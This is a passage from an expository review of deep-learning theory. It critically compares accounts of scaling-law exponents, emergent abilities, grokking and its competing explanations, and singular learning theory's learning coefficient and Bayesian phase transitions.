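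The irreducible loss is also a problem. The formula describes the loss minus H∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues apparently fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the whole loss, both for γ and for the observed exponent. Not subtracting H∞ makes both numbers too small, as in the example at the start of this section. The errors may largely cancel, since the prediction depends on γ, so the agreement could well be real, but the numbers probably aren't the exponents that the formula defines. The slope for TinyStories also flattened with more data. With all twelve points, the observed range was 0.149–0.175, mostly below the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expected the prediction to fail once the usable context approached the models' maximum, but an irreducible loss would also flatten the curve.

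The most important assumption is that a network quickly learns to use the connections it can detect. A network might be able to detect a connection 20 tokens back and still take a long time to exploit it. If the loss from using the available context poorly falls as P^−δ, the full derivation gives an exponent equal to the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). The simple formula, γ/(2β), therefore holds only when δ is larger, a condition Cagnetta and colleagues call fast learning. They found that this condition held in one model for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They expect it to fail in shallow networks and kernel methods, which need far more data as the context grows.

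Gradient descent enters the theory only through δ. The rest of the derivation would apply to any learner that quickly makes good use of the context available to it, so it doesn't explain why deep networks trained by gradient descent are such learners. On artificial data with a hierarchical structure, convolutional networks can also do better than the threshold for usable context implies, because they reuse what they learn at one position everywhere else.

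The theory is also far from passing question 6. The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Cagnetta and colleagues say they don't know whether their conclusions hold at that scale.

### A rival exponent of one third

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents of large language models don't depend on the details of the data. Language models use softmax to turn scores into probabilities. To make the right token nearly certain, training has to push its score far above the others. As that gap widens, the gradient shrinks and progress slows. In Liu and Gore's derivation, the loss then falls as the inverse cube root of training time. Large models usually train on each piece of text only once, so more data means more steps, and the exponent for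 data is also 1/3. Changes to the data or the architecture should alter the constant B but not the exponent.

They combine this with superposition and with a similar argument about layers, in which the loss falls as 1/depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of weights grows as the cube of the width, so the exponent for model size is also 1/3.

Liu and Gore object that the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 from Cagnetta's group match only early training, and that the loss later falls more steeply, with an exponent near 1/3. When they let the exponent vary for four Pythia models, they got values from 0.31 to 0.37. The Chinchilla values of 0.28 and 0.37 lie on either side of 1/3. Most of Liu and Gore's fits are weaker evidence, because they fixed the exponents at the theoretical values, adjusted the constants, and left out models with too little training. The average of 0.51 from Barkeshli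 and colleagues is hard to reconcile with either theory, although it comes from much smaller networks.

The two theories may describe different limits, as Liu and Gore suggest. Cagnetta's group trained on the same text many times and stopped tuning only when the loss on new text was as low as they could get it, so data, not training time, was the limit. In single-pass training, time and data run out together. The different exponents for TinyStories and WikiText are evidence against a universal value when data alone is limited, but they are not direct evidence about single-pass training.

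A theory of this kind needs predictions beyond the exponent. The softmax account also predicts that the scores themselves grow as the cube root of training time. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found this growth in some attention heads of language models, the units that determine which earlier tokens to draw on, but not in the final layer, which produces the next-token probabilities. The result supports the mechanism but suggests it operates in a different part of the network.

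The clearest test would be to shuffle passages so that distant correlations fade faster, then train otherwise identical models on the original and altered text in a single pass. With γ and β remeasured on the altered text, Cagnetta's formula would generally predict a different exponent. On Liu and Gore's account, the two curves should have the same exponent but different constants.

### From loss to abilities

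Even a complete theory of the loss would not explain what a model can do at a given loss. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones did much better, and called such abilities emergent. On a set of arithmetic problems, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion weights. Wei's group argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

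Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the loss on each token is L, the model gives each right token a probability of e^(−L) and the whole answer e^(−10L). In the table below, each tenfold increase in computation halves L.

| Computation | Loss per token | Each token right | Whole answer right |
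|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 94% | 54% |

The loss follows a power law throughout, but the last column alone shows almost nothing for the first two rows and then a rapid rise.

Schaeffer's group tested this by rescoring the same outputs, an unusually clean test because the models don't change. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. In a large public collection of tasks, more than nine in ten of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The group also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

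This explains many reported jumps, though they still matter, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. It doesn't explain every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same training loss and found they performed about equally well. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even when measured with a continuous score. Michaud's account is consistent with this, because a smooth overall curve can combine many skills that each appear abruptly at a different time.

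Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is also difficult to forecast because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one, as Schaeffer and other colleagues pointed out in a later paper. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent. Its loss on that answer is 1.20 however the remaining probability is divided, but it chooses correctly if the most probable wrong answer has 25 per cent and incorrectly if that answer has 35 per cent.

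Forecasters usually fit two curves, one from model size and data to the loss on a particular task, and one from that loss to accuracy. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues fitted both curves to small models that took about 1 per cent of the computation of the target models, which had 7 and 13 billion weights. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points.

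Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed earlier results in 2025 and found predictable scaling on only 39 per cent of tasks. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different validation text, could completely alter the trend. Later that year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues were more optimistic after fitting a power law directly to the logarithm of accuracy, rather than predicting accuracy from the loss. They kept the ratio of data to weights fixed and reported better forecasts than the two-stage method gave for models of up to 17 billion weights. Both methods fit their curves separately for each task, because none of the theories of the scaling exponent implies how accuracy on a task should depend on the loss.

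## Delayed generalisation and its competing explanations

Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run, while the model and its data stay the same. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found a case of this when they trained small Transformers to complete tables of arithmetic. Many of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 is 1. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they had to learn the rule from the examples.

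In the best-known run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got almost every training example right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". Modular addition, which shows the same delay, has since become the standard test case.

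The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In one task, when the model trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, accuracy on training examples and on new ones rose nearly together.

A theory of grokking has to explain why a network that already fits its training examples later moves to a solution that generalises, and why the move takes so long.

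### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these pairs quickly and generalised after about 10,000 passes through them. The researchers then worked out from the weights how the trained network adds.

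The network represents each number a as an angle on a circle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It uses trigonometric identities to combine the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 when c is correct. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, since with k = 1 an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

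Nanda and colleagues checked this by altering the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent.

They also used the five frequencies to look back over the training run. The "restricted loss" is the loss when only these frequencies remain in the outputs. The "excluded loss" is the training loss when only these frequencies are removed. During the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising without the circuit. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which means the network increasingly relied on the circuit even for examples it had memorised. The test loss hardly moved during this period and dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left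 of the memorised solution.

The generalising circuit therefore grew gradually, and the jump in accuracy came after most of that growth. But computing either measure requires knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network. They say they cannot predict when a network will grok.

Other networks learn to add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar Transformers on addition modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other, with attention held constant, learned a method they call the Pizza. The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. On a clock face, the midpoints between 1 and 3, between 12 and 4, and between 6 and 10 all lie on the line through 2 and 8, and each pair adds up to 4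 on a clock. The line therefore identifies the answer. The method works poorly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre, so the network combines several circles.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the second network's outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Both methods can solve the task, so high accuracy doesn't show which one a network uses. The number of frequencies also varies, and according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than one-layer Transformers did.

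### Large weights and late features

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. As the norm increases, the training loss typically falls and then stays low, forming an L-shaped curve, while the test loss falls and then rises, forming a U. A network with large starting weights can therefore fit its training examples straight away but generalises only once weight decay has shrunk the weights to the bottom of the U. Using this account, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

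A linear model with two weights shows how weight decay can take so long. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct weights are 1 and 0, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Gradient descent soon brings w₁ close to 1, and the training error almost vanishes. Since w₂ has no effect on the training error, only weight decay can reduce it. If w₂ starts at 5 and shrinks by 0.1 per cent at each step, it is still 1.8 after 1,000 steps but only 0.03 after 5,000. The model therefore starts to do well on new inputs long after it has fitted the training examples.

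Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in linear regression with weight decay, and that suitable training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived that the delay in linear models with weak weight decay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and β the momentum. Halving λ should therefore double the delay.

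Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed a different cause in 2023, a switch from lazy to rich training. In their account, the network first fits its examples with the features it started with, and learns more suitable ones much later. They produced grokking in a two-layer network with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and controlled the delay by scaling the network's output. Grokking required starting features that suited the task badly and a training set large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that it did so immediately.

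### Circuit efficiency

Weight decay favours the right solution in the two-weight example because the correct value of w₂ is zero. It is less obvious why weight decay should favour the right solution in modular addition. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the rule for addition can be stored with smaller weights than a long list of answers.

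One explanation of delayed generalisation assumes that a network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, both of which give the right answers on the training examples. A circuit is efficient if it gives the right answers high scores with small weights. Once the answers are right, raising their scores still lowers the cross-entropy loss, because the network becomes more confident, but higher scores need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network will memorise first and generalise later.

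To test whether these ingredients suffice, Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which the two circuits were fixed lookup tables and training adjusted only their strengths. The simulation grokked, but when they made the generalising circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both circuits learned equally fast, there was no delay. This shows how grokking could arise, but Varma and colleagues had built all the ingredients into the simulation.

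They then asked how efficiency depends on the amount of data. A circuit that has learned the rule doesn't need to change for a new training example, but a memorising circuit has to store it. As a rough illustration, suppose memorising needs one unit of squared weight per example, and the rule needs 1,000 units however many examples there are. Memorising then needs less squared weight until the dataset reaches 1,000 examples, after which the rule needs less. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion, so it shouldn't move this point.

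One test of the claim about efficiency compared networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given score, but the generalising networks did not. Both kinds varied a good deal between random initialisations.

The critical size also leads to predictions of two behaviours that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had observed before. If a network that has already grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, so the network should lose its ability to generalise, which they call ungrokking. This resembles the tendency of networks to forget old tasks when they train on new ones, but here the training data contains nothing new. The loss of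 accuracy should also set in sharply around one dataset size and shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay.

Varma and colleagues observed all of this. They trained networks on the full addition table until they had perfect accuracy, then continued training on small subsets of it. Below a certain subset size, the networks still got the pairs in the subset right, but their accuracy on the rest of the table fell to almost zero. The accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay nearly coincided. This collapse, called ungrokking, also occurred on other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and in most of them the threshold was again independent of weight decay.

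The second prediction, semi-grokking, is that a network trained from scratch on a dataset near the critical size may end up with a mixture of the two circuits and so have middling accuracy. Varma and colleagues ran ten random starts at each of 20 dataset sizes, from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, including one with a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully, and they guess that many of the semi-grokked runs would have done the same with more time.

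Ungrokking is much stronger evidence for the theory than semi-grokking. It follows from the theory's argument, and the opposite result would have seriously undermined the theory. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that semi-grokking is "not strictly implied", because training might instead have settled on one circuit or the other. The theory would therefore have survived if none of the 200 runs had semi-grokked.

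The experiments also showed that the critical size isn't a single number. An accuracy of about 70 per cent required around 2,000 pairs in a semi-grokking run but only 800 to 1,000 in the ungrokking runs. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept is oversimplified, since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. They also estimated the size from training runs rather than calculating it from the architecture and the task.

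A larger gap is that the theory does not fully explain the delay. It derives which circuit should win, but it assumes that the generalising circuit is learned more slowly (question 1). Varma and colleagues leave open why this is so, and why the delay increases steeply as the training set shrinks.

### Grokking without weight decay

The circuit-efficiency theory can't explain the experiment that made grokking famous, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay in it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their account. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking usually takes longer when weight decay is weak.

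On its own, this suggestion is only compatible with the evidence, but it can be made more definite. Varma and colleagues cite work showing that, in some networks, long training with the cross-entropy loss increases the margin relative to the size of the weights. The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. This relative margin is close to their definition of efficiency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also cites a proof that one solution to modular addition has the largest possible margin.

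The networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without some form of regularisation. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this kind of failure to the computer's arithmetic. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one scores 20 more than the wrong one. To find the right answer's probability, the softmax divides 1 by 1 + e^(−20), which is about 1.000000002. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so it rounds this sum to 1. The loss on that example is then exactly zero, and the network learns almost nothing more from it. In 64-bit arithmetic this doesn't happen until the gap between the scores reaches about 37.

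Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. When they switched the softmax to 64-bit arithmetic, test accuracy rose further before the collapse. When they replaced the softmax with a version that grows less steeply, networks grokked on the usual tasks without any regularisation. The collapse explains why an unregularised network may never generalise, but not why one that does generalise takes so long. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to an earlier stage of training, in which the network lowers its loss mainly by scaling up its existing scores.

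| Explanation | Cause of delay or failure | Intervention | Needs weight decay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Weights start too large and shrink slowly | Enlarge the starting weights | Yes |
| Circuit efficiency | The more efficient circuit is slower to learn | Remove training data after grokking | Yes, or another force that favours efficiency |
| Lazy to rich | Suitable features develop late | Rescale the output | No |
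| Softmax collapse | Rounding stops learning too early | Use finer arithmetic or another softmax | No |

These accounts conflict only if someone claims that one of them covers every case. A linear model can grok without learning any features, so grokking doesn't require a switch from lazy to rich training. Kumar's group showed that it doesn't require weight decay either. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes another simple model that groks without weight decay. In that model, leftover noise can hold back test accuracy even when the model has almost fully learned the useful feature.

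It is harder to say which cause operates in a given network. For Transformers that learn modular addition with weight decay, ungrokking favours the circuit-efficiency explanation, because a network that has already learned good features has no obvious reason to lose them when some training examples are removed. The weight-norm explanation complements circuit efficiency more than it competes with it. Varma and colleagues treat large initial weights as one possible reason why a generalising circuit is slow to emerge, though not the reason in arithmetic tasks. Other proposed explanations involve spikes in the loss, random walks among solutions that fit the training data, and phase changes in the Bayesian posterior.

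### Is grokking worth explaining?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, think that much of this work has limited value. They call grokking an edge case, a surprising result that rarely if ever occurs in practice. It mostly occurs with small arithmetic datasets or greatly enlarged initial weights. They say the same of double descent, which they expect ordinary regularisation to remove. Their third example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could match its accuracy if trained alone. This seems to be true, but the known way to find the subnetwork reliably is to train the large network first.

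There is some evidence that grokking fades even in arithmetic as the modulus grows. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how quickly networks of different sizes memorise and generalise, and extrapolated the trends to larger moduli. As the extrapolation predicted, the range of network sizes that consistently grok narrowed. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes tested showed delayed generalisation in all ten runs.

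Jeffares and van der Schaar object to narrow explanations that fit one curiosity and predict nothing else. To illustrate the problem, they counted the weights in a network that round to a prime number, and found that the count tracked test performance in both grokking and double descent. The grokking network's weights start close to zero, and neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so primes appear only as the weights grow. Jeffares and van der Schaar still want researchers to study edge cases, but as tests of broad theories of optimisation or generalisation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) attempts this. It derives a general condition for networks with weight decay to generalise, and treats grokking as the "worst case", in which certain errors die away long after the training loss is small.

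By this standard, circuit efficiency is more than a narrow explanation. Varma and colleagues also offer it as a partial answer to the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues raised with random labels. On their account, a network can fit a large set of real labels more efficiently by learning a rule than by memorising them, but random labels have no such rule.

Jeffares and van der Schaar judge explanations largely by their usefulness, and argue that even a noisy guess about usefulness is better than none. That seems reasonable for deciding what to study, but usefulness is a poor guide to what is true, as batch normalisation showed.

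They also recommend preregistration, which means recording a hypothesis and the planned test before running the experiment. This would make it harder to present a known result as a prediction. It would have added little for ungrokking, since readers can check that the prediction follows from the theory. It would have been more useful for semi-grokking, where the theory allowed two outcomes and the researchers had to decide how many of the 200 runs counted.

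Another recommendation is for researchers to try harder to reconcile rival explanations, which they seldom compare directly. For grokking, someone could train one set of networks and vary weight decay, output scale, numerical precision and the amount of data together. The four accounts in the table differ on which of these changes should matter most.

### Grokking-like behaviour in language models

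If grokking occurred in ordinary language-model training, it would no longer be an edge case. But most language models see each piece of text only about once, so they don't go through a long period of training on data they have already memorised. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) therefore adapts the definition of grokking to single-pass training on mixed web text.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) studied grammar using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". They identified the shortest phrase in each sentence that contains the contrast and its relevant context, and used exposure to these phrases in place of the usual division into training and test examples. They report delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena, and changes in the model's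 internal representation of grammar over the same period.

These delays may well be real, but they are weak evidence of grokking in the original sense. A language model learns thousands of things at different times, and Michaud's theory of separate skills also predicts that it will learn some rules later than others. Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many circuits that vary widely in speed and efficiency, but their explanation of the sharp jump in arithmetic assumes that no circuits fall between the memorising and generalising ones.

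Comparing a model before and after it generalises shows what changed but not why, and the circuit-efficiency theory suggests an experiment that could show the cause. Researchers would take a model that has learned one of these grammatical rules and continue training it on a small, repeated set of sentences that use the rule. If the mechanism the theory proposes is also at work here, the model should lose the general rule once the set is small enough, and the size at which this happens should be the same for any strength of weight decay.

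## Singular learning theory and the gap between Bayesian and gradient learning

The circuit-efficiency theory ranks solutions by the size of the weights they need, whereas singular learning theory ranks them partly by how many nearby weight settings do almost equally well. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out singular learning theory in a 2009 book on Bayesian statistics, and its theorems describe an idealised Bayesian learner that doesn't use gradient descent. Researchers disagree about how much one can infer from these theorems about networks trained by gradient descent.

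### Many settings for one function

A network can usually compute the same function with many different weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections preserves the function, as does the rescaling of rectifier units discussed earlier. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values. Statisticians call a model with this kind of redundancy singular.

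The learning coefficient, λ, measures the redundancy near a minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly as ε^λ, so a small λ means that many nearby settings remain good even by a strict standard. Here are three examples with two weights:

| Loss near the minimum | Settings within ε | λ | Shrinkage when ε is 10,000 times smaller |
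|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc of area πε | 1 | 10,000 times |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | a strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 100 times |
| w₁⁴ (w₂ has no effect) | a strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 10 times |

In a model with no redundancy, λ is half the number of weights. Theorists therefore treat λ as a measure of complexity that excludes redundant weights and counts some of the others only partially.

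Dinh and colleagues' objection to sharpness does not apply to λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that smooth changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged. For the two-weight loss (ab − 1)², λ is 1/2 both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1, although the sharpness is about 50 times higher at the second point.

### The trade-off between fit and simplicity

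A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over all weight settings. It multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that the setting gives to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which produces the posterior. A region of settings can have a high posterior probability because its best setting fits the data very well, or because a great many of its settings fit fairly well.

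The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its posterior probability, before the rescaling. Watanabe proved that for a large number of samples, n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss per sample at the region's best setting and the logarithm is natural. The formula leaves out smaller terms. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability, and a difference of 10 in free energy makes one region about 22,000 times as probable as another.

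Suppose a simple region has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a λ lower by 5. The simple region has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than 5 log n, which holds until about n = 4,200. The change, which theorists call a phase transition, is abrupt. At 3,500 samples the simple region is over 300 times as probable as the complex one, but at 5,000 samples the complex region is more than 1,600 times as probable as the simple one.

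In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré points out another theorem, that a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data falls as λ/n. A model with 1,000 weights and no redundancy has λ = 500, so with 10,000 samples its excess loss is about 0.05. If redundancy reduces λ to 50, the excess loss is about 0.005.

These are rigorous results about Bayesian posteriors as n grows without limit. People often make a much larger claim for the theory. The online summary of one talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, states that it "explains why neural networks generalize". That would be true only if gradient descent ended up in the regions the posterior favours and those regions contained functions that suit real data.

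### Does gradient descent sample like a Bayesian?

In theory, gradient descent with added random noise of the right size, run for long enough, visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) uses this to explain why a Bayesian sampler tends to land in broad minima. But ordinary training runs have a different kind of noise and stop much sooner, so experiments have to test whether they resemble Bayesian learning.

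Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, directly compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches, with Bayesian sampling. They trained a network a million times, from different random weights, to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified them all correctly. They then recorded each trained network's answers on 100 test images and treated each pattern of answers as a separate function, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. For comparison, they drew a million functions from an approximate Bayesian posterior.

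SGD and Bayesian sampling found 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70 per cent of the results from SGD and 99.96 per cent of those from Bayesian sampling. The average error rate was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for Bayesian sampling. Other optimisers and datasets gave similar results, though the two methods sometimes agreed less closely.

This agreement is impressive, but some of it may have a less interesting explanation. Errors on different images were roughly independent, so the agreement largely means that both methods tended to get the same digits wrong, as two unrelated but competent classifiers might. Such agreement isn't guaranteed, though, because when Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent itself, the functions they found accounted for only 65.8 per cent of the results from SGD.

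The tasks were all simple binary classification. The Bayesian results also relied on a Gaussian-process approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks whose hidden units don't adapt to the data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the resemblance holds when a network has to learn new features.

### The volume argument

Mingard and colleagues took their account of generalisation from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). A network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one, because many more weight settings produce simple functions. If SGD roughly samples from the weight settings that fit the training data, it will usually find a simple function.

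This volume argument counts all the settings that give a function, so it doesn't need λ, which describes how the volume shrinks around one of them. Like Wilson's account, it also needs the data to be simple. Louis (2025) notes in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* that the bias fades in deep tanh networks when the random weights are large enough.

### Phase transitions in a toy model

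*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network small enough that λ can be calculated exactly. The network compresses six features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. It represents each feature as an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The network represents all six features in the hexagon solution but ignores one in the pentagon solution.

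| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon's λ is higher by 1.5 because it fixes three more numbers, the two coordinates of the extra arrow and a bias. Chen and colleagues forecast that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 samples. When they sampled from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. Nobody had fitted λ to these samples, so this is a good test of the theory as an account of Bayesian learning (question 2).

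Gradient descent runs passed through some of the same polygons, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell. But Chen and colleagues never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior favours the hexagon at the 1,000 samples they trained on. None of the transitions they list ends at the hexagon. They suggest that a barrier may separate the two regions, or that the move is very unlikely at each step.

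They accept that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition and propose the weaker Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever training moves a network from one region to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. The missing hexagon doesn't contradict this, because the hypothesis allows the posterior to make moves that training never does. For the same reason, the hypothesis can't predict which moves training will make.

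### Stages in small transformers

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that studies how structures inside a network form during training. It depends on estimating λ, since nobody can calculate it for an ordinary network. Edmund Lau and colleagues devised the usual estimator. A sampler wanders around the current weights w*, held close by a penalty on distance, and the estimate is

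λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. If nβ is 1,000 and the average loss is 0.05 higher than at w*, the estimate is 50.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate in a language model with about 3 million weights. They used the points where the curve levelled off to divide training into five stages, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure.

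| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and uses token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to track the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, which help the model use repeated text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

This measure doesn't require anyone to know the network's algorithm in advance, unlike those that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking. But a language model early in training is always learning something, so finding a change in most of the intervals isn't very surprising. Despite the title of this version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing that changes in λ cause the development to future work.

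The estimate also fell during the third stage, and during two long stages in a smaller network trained on regression problems. The free-energy formula allows this, since lowering λ at the same loss lowers F. But λ rises in the theory's standard examples of phase transitions, and Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the falls is an open problem. Because the theory allows λ to rise or fall, these curves are compatible with it but can't be derived from it.

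Later work applies similar measurements more widely. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model, and cites several studies from 2025 and 2026 in support. It is still an assumption that this describes SGD well (question 1). The 3-million-weight model is about 2,000 times smaller than the largest one used to test muP, so it provides little evidence on question 6.

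*Patterning* (2026) applies the theory to intervention (question 4). It uses susceptibilities, which measure how a network's structure responds to small changes in the training data, and targets λ to choose between solutions with equal loss. This tests the theory better than matching curves does, provided the change in data doesn't favour one solution for some other reason.

### A preference for which functions?

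Joar Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory can't explain generalisation even for a Bayesian learner, because its theorems hold for almost any way of turning weights into functions, including ways that favour functions that generalise poorly.

A one-weight model illustrates his point. Let f(x) = x⁴ + w³(1 − x⁴), and suppose the only training example is f(1) = 1, which every value of w fits. At w = 1 the function is the constant 1, and at w = 0 it is the curve x⁴. The coefficient w³ stays within 0.001 of 0 for all w between −0.1 and 0.1, but it stays within 0.001 of 1 only over a range about 0.0007 wide. A random choice of w is therefore about 300 times as likely to land this close to the curve as to the constant. The curve also has the lower λ, 1/6 compared with 1/2, when each is taken as the true function.

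Foré replies that the theory does account for how weights become functions, because λ depends on it. That is true once someone has calculated λ for a particular network. But the general theorem doesn't determine which functions will have a low λ. Similarly, the compression bounds hold even for a prior that gives short codes to convoluted functions.

In the discussion below *my criticism of singular learning theory*, Skalse calls his own polynomial example "definitely pathological" and agrees that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks. Daniel Murfet, who worked on both the toy model and the transformer study, thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalise, but concedes that it does not explain why neural networks actually do. In his view, it reduces that problem to explaining why networks trained on natural data have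 a low λ. This seems a fair description of what the theory has achieved, and it is much less than the talk's summary claims.

### Large samples and uncertain estimates

The free-energy formula applies as n goes to infinity with the number of weights fixed, but large networks often have more weights than training examples, so the omitted terms may matter. In the toy model, the two leading terms alone would put the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 450 samples, not 600. The difference presumably comes from the smaller terms, which Chen and colleagues say can be important when n is low.

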